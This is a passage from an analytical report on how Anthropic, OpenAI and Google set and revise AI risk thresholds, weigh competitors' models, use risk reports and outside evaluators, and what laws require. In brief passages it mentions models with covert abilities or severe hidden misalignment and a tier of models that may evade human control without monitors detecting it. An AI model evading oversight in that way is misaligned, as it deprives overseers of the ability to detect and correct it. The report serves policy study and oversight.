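| Anthropic, April 2026: its Long-Term Benefit Trust can request outside reviews and must approve the reviewers | Tighter | None given |
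| Anthropic, July 2026: must disclose when it redacts a public risk report | Tighter | Its previous report already did so |

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a body of trustees, separate from Anthropic's management, that helps choose the company's directors.

Counting the rows would be misleading because the changes differ so much in importance. The 2025 version of Anthropic's policy let the company deploy a model beyond a threshold only with the required safeguards in place. When Anthropic dropped that rule in February 2026, it made a larger change than all its procedural improvements together. The timing of some changes is also a reason for suspicion. For example, Anthropic narrowed its security standard for insiders in the same month that it first had to apply the standard.

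Critics disagreed about the February change. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that it broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. GovAI worried in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that other companies would use it as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, but concluded that admitting constraints was better than keeping commitments a company would not follow. Both points seem right, because a company that expects to break a promise should say so early, but doing so does little for people who have already acted on the promise.

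Anthropic's threshold for AI research is the best test of whether developers make thresholds harder to reach. In July 2026, Anthropic narrowed it to exclude cases where AI merely keeps progress steady. For example, if a chip shortage would have halved the pace of progress and AI tools restored it to normal, AI would have doubled the pace compared with a world without it. This would not count towards the threshold, because overall progress would not have sped up. Anthropic said it wanted to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement, which it admitted had proved hard to define.

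Four months later, Anthropic said it had met the narrower threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a securities filing of 10 November in which the company based this claim on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". In a document dated 9 November and published with its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic said it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible because an expected doubling in the pace of progress can meet the threshold, even if no existing model could replace the company's researchers.

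So Anthropic did not move this threshold far enough to avoid crossing it. But by November, crossing it could require the company to delay its work only in certain situations that depended on its competitors, such as when it had a clear lead over them. A developer has less reason to move a threshold when crossing it has few consequences, so the fact that a threshold hasn't moved is weak evidence that it constrains the developer.

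In 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update its framework again before any of its models reached a Critical level. Astra reached one in September 2026, before OpenAI had published the update. Axios noted that most of the existing document dated from 2023. OpenAI therefore had to apply a rule it already considered out of date, which helps explain why it improvised a series of pauses.

Keeping a definition fixed is therefore not always safer than revising it. A developer could reduce suspicion about a revision by assessing its next model or two under both the old and new definitions. If the verdicts matched, the revision would have made no practical difference so far. Outsiders would also be able to see if the revision had removed a requirement for safeguards.

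### Proportionate responses and comparable models

A response is proportionate if the burden it imposes matches the danger it removes. This is hard to judge from a model's abilities alone, because the danger also depends on what attackers can get elsewhere. Strict safeguards on a new model may prevent most of the harm if attackers have no equally capable alternative, but may protect almost nobody if they can already download one.

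Google calls proportionality central to its decisions and describes it as balancing safety with innovation. It also profits from the innovation, so the principle gives it a good deal of freedom. All three leading developers have clauses that let them consider comparisons with other companies' models when deciding how much risk to accept, but the conditions vary.

| Developer | When the comparison counts | Conditions |
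|---|---|---|
| Google | When deciding whether the misuse risk of a release is acceptable, or how well to protect a model's weights | No fixed minimum; Google also weighs its safeguards, the size of the release and past incidents |
| OpenAI | When another developer has a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards | OpenAI must announce the change, avoid a meaningful increase in overall risk, stay more protective than the other developer and share information to show this |
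| Anthropic | When AI risk across the industry is high and Anthropic relies partly on the comparison to justify going ahead | Anthropic must publish an analysis of its competitors, the benefits of continuing and its efforts to warn the public; its board and trust must approve if the comparison plays a major role |

Google lists other public models among its considerations for misuse thresholds, but not for machine-learning research thresholds. This makes sense because much of the danger from a research model arises inside the company that uses it, and a competitor's public model does not reduce that danger. For security, Google considers other public models for both kinds of threshold. It can also accept weaker security if it judges that the benefits of openly releasing the weights outweigh the risks.

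The case for these clauses is that safeguards can hinder legitimate users. A filter that stops a criminal may also stop a hospital's security team, and if the criminal can use another model, the filter hinders only the hospital. A written clause is also better than an unwritten exception because it lets the public know when the developer is relying on someone else's behaviour.

The argument against them is that several developers may all use the same reasoning. In this hypothetical example, two companies have equally capable models. The figures are the yearly chance of a severe attack.

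| | Company B uses safeguards | Company B does not |
|---|---|---|
| Company A uses safeguards | 0.1% | 2% |
| Company A does not | 2% | 2.1% |

If company A expects company B to go without safeguards, A dropping its own adds only 0.1 percentage points to the risk, which looks negligible. B can reason the same way about A. If both drop their safeguards, the risk is 2.1%, although together they could have kept it at 0.1%. Koessler and colleagues warn that companies could behave recklessly in this way, partly because each expects the others to be reckless. They also note that for many AI risks it is unclear what the comparison should include. If it includes a company's own earlier models, each new release can appear to add little risk.

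OpenAI must keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, which prevents two companies from repeatedly undercutting each other. But the least careful company still roughly determines how far OpenAI may relax its safeguards. The condition about overall risk is stricter, but OpenAI judges for itself whether it has met that condition.

Percentage increases in risk can also be misleading. Koessler and colleagues recommend measuring added risk in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks would kill far more people than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. Anthropic promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant absolute risks, even if they add little to the risk from other developers' models.

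Comparisons with competitors can also make a developer more careful. If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model can show that catastrophic risk is contained, it commits to matching or exceeding their overall protection, and to delaying its own work until it can. If a single competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic commits to making a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delaying its work.

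These clauses are easiest to defend when attackers can already download a comparable model, because nobody can recall the downloaded copies. They are harder to defend when a competitor offers its model only through a website, because the competitor could still add safeguards. They are weakest when the competitor's model doesn't exist yet, because the comparison rests on a forecast that the developer's own release may help make true.

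### Risk limits, lower levels and regular reports

Some of these problems come from using capability as a proxy for risk. Koessler and colleagues therefore consider setting limits on the risk itself, as other industries do. In the British nuclear industry, a yearly risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Between those limits, many industries require operators to keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Under such a rule, a developer would have to do more as the risk rose, rather than act only once a model crossed a single threshold.

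Risk limits also allow comparisons between domains. A cyber threshold and a biological threshold may correspond to very different amounts of expected harm without anyone noticing, whereas the same limit on deaths or financial losses can apply to both. Setting the limit in advance makes it harder for a company to decide that whatever risk it finds is acceptable.

Thresholds are hard to set mainly because nobody can estimate the risks reliably. A limit on risk also gives the company a reason to produce low estimates, and the uncertainty makes those estimates easy to defend. Koessler and colleagues suggest giving different stages of an attack to different assessors, so that no assessor could easily manipulate the overall estimate. For example, one might estimate how much a model helps with acquiring a biological agent, and another how much it helps with releasing it.

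The limit itself is also hard to choose, because other industries differ widely on how much risk is acceptable. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, Koessler and colleagues cite acceptable yearly probabilities ranging from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country. The number of separate limits matters too, because the risks add up. American regulators once limited three hazards of a rocket launch to 30 in a million each, then replaced those limits with a combined limit of 100 in a million. An AI developer that accepted a risk of one in 10,000 in each of four domains would be accepting about four in 10,000 overall.

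Lower capability levels, such as Google's tracked levels, are a more modest change. The GovAI member's commentary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls them good practice because they prompt assessment and safeguards before a risk becomes severe. OpenAI, however, dropped its Low and Medium levels in 2025 because they played no practical part in its decisions. thezvi objected that the four levels had given people a scale for discussing how dangerous a model was, even when the lower ones triggered nothing.

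An extra level makes the change from no response to a full one more gradual, but it adds another threshold to define. If neither threshold is clear, as with Google's two levels for weapons of mass destruction, having two may cause more disagreement than having one.

Anthropic produces risk reports regularly, whether or not a model has crossed a capability threshold. The reports cover all its public models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research, and they explain whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. The company also publishes a roadmap of safety goals and grades its own progress towards them.

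The misalignment section of the August report shows how such an argument can work. It makes eight main claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, and that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. A critic can therefore identify a claim that fails and ask how much of the conclusion depends on it, which would not be possible if the report stated only that the models were below a threshold.

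| Approach | What prompts action | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability threshold | A model can do a described task | Testers can check it | Leaves out defences and other models |
| Risk threshold | Estimated harm exceeds a limit | Allows comparison between domains | Estimates are unreliable |
| Lower tracked level | A model could cause lesser harm | Earlier and smaller response | Adds another line to define |
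| Regular risk report | The date | Considers abilities, safeguards and benefits together | Does not itself require any safeguard |

Reports have a serious weakness in that the company judges its own work. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether the analysis is adequate and what to do next. GovAI values the reports for their transparency but notes that they still rely largely on what the company says about itself. Reports therefore work better alongside thresholds than in place of them. A threshold commits the company to a response before it knows how inconvenient that response will be, and a report can explain why the threshold no longer fits the danger.

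OpenAI's plan for safety documentation would require the company to have a written argument before continuing a frontier training run. OpenAI treats full safety cases as an aspiration and acknowledges that it will be difficult to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

### Can developers judge themselves?

A company that finds its own model too dangerous may lose revenue, customers and its lead over competitors. Even an honest company can misjudge the danger, because most of the evidence about thresholds is ambiguous and people tend to interpret ambiguous evidence in the way that lets them continue.

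Developers have some internal checks. Anthropic shares its unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees, lets staff report breaches anonymously and promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to silence safety concerns. About once a year, it also has an outside party review whether it followed its procedures, but not whether its conclusions were right. These measures make a bad decision harder to hide, but the people who can object to it still work for the company.

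Outside testing has mostly been at the developer's discretion. OpenAI's framework provides for it when the company decides a model warrants deeper testing and a suitable tester is available. In the commentary, the GovAI member criticizes Google for promising to involve outsiders only "as needed", without saying when or what information they would receive. Anthropic requires an outside review of a risk report, either public or private, if its Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one. It also requires a full public review if the report covers a "highly capable" model and redactions prevent readers from judging the report's conclusions. Reviewers cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic. In a public review, they publish their own assessment, including whether the redactions were reasonable.

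The policy calls a model highly capable if the model itself crosses the threshold for automated research. Anthropic has said that the threshold is met, but its November decision was about the company's expected progress, and it did not think its newest model had crossed the threshold. Read literally, the policy might not yet require an outside review unless the trust asks for one.

Outsiders gained much more access in late 2026. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that six METR staff had received access similar to an employee's. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Both companies can require redactions, and OpenAI can also ask evaluators to delay publication.

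METR published its first results under this arrangement on 5 November. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. On the same day, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported an outside group's finding that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as a year earlier.

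Five days later, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold. METR's work may have influenced that decision, but the order of events does not prove it. According to Zinner, an earlier version of the securities filing had already warned that Anthropic might "imminently meet" the threshold.

Readers still cannot check most of METR's reasoning. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it meant to remove information that could speed up other developers. That concern is fair for a threshold about dangerous acceleration, but it also fits Anthropic's commercial interests.

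METR could disclose that redactions existed and whether its findings depended on them. The public therefore has to trust METR instead of Anthropic, which is an improvement because METR has less to gain from a favourable verdict. METR had access to the redacted evidence but reported that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain. A critical review also does not block a release, because the company makes the final decision.

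### What the law requires

Governments have mostly required developers to have thresholds without deciding where they should be.

| Rule | What it requires | What the developer decides |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice, for companies that sign it | Assessing four systemic risks and defining measurable tiers, including one that the model has not reached | Where the tiers lie and how much risk is acceptable |
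| California's SB 53 | Publishing a framework, describing its thresholds for catastrophic capabilities and following it | Where the thresholds lie, how to test for them and most of the response |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Publishing a safety framework and reporting critical safety incidents within 72 hours | The position of any capability threshold |

Even such loose requirements can have an effect. OpenAI's own framework has no threshold for loss of control, but the company's compliance document defines three tiers. A model in the highest tier outperforms the best human experts on most complex projects, works alone for long periods and may evade human control without monitors reliably detecting it. OpenAI calls most of these tiers exploratory. It has not defined comparable tiers for harmful manipulation, which it thinks is easier to address by monitoring models after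 release.

A company that must by law follow whatever framework it publishes also has a reason to promise less, or to keep its ambitions in a separate document. OpenAI and Anthropic both have separate documents for legal compliance. OpenAI names its Frontier Governance Framework as the one California's law requires, so the commitment to halt in its Preparedness Framework may not be enforceable under that law. Google has not published a separate compliance framework, which the GovAI member tentatively welcomes in the commentary.

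Fines under New York's RAISE Act may be too small to change a major decision. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the law covers large frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. That is less than 0.2% of any covered company's annual revenue. Bad publicity or lost customer trust could easily cost more.

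Lawmakers have been more willing to set numbers for computing power. The EU's AI Act classifies general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations as posing systemic risk. Computing power is easy to measure and to forecast before training ends, but it is a poor measure of what a particular model can do. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using it only to decide which models to examine more closely.

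They also argue that regulators are the most legitimate bodies to decide how much risk is acceptable, since the public bears the harm. A regulator could set that limit without writing every capability threshold. Developers would work out which capabilities would exceed the limit, and outside evaluators would check their work. But the regulator would need enough expertise to challenge a company's estimates, and perhaps to produce its own. California's law comes closest to setting such a limit. Its definition of catastrophic risk specifies the scale of harm, the same 50 deaths or $1 billion that OpenAI's compliance document uses, but not a maximum acceptable probability.
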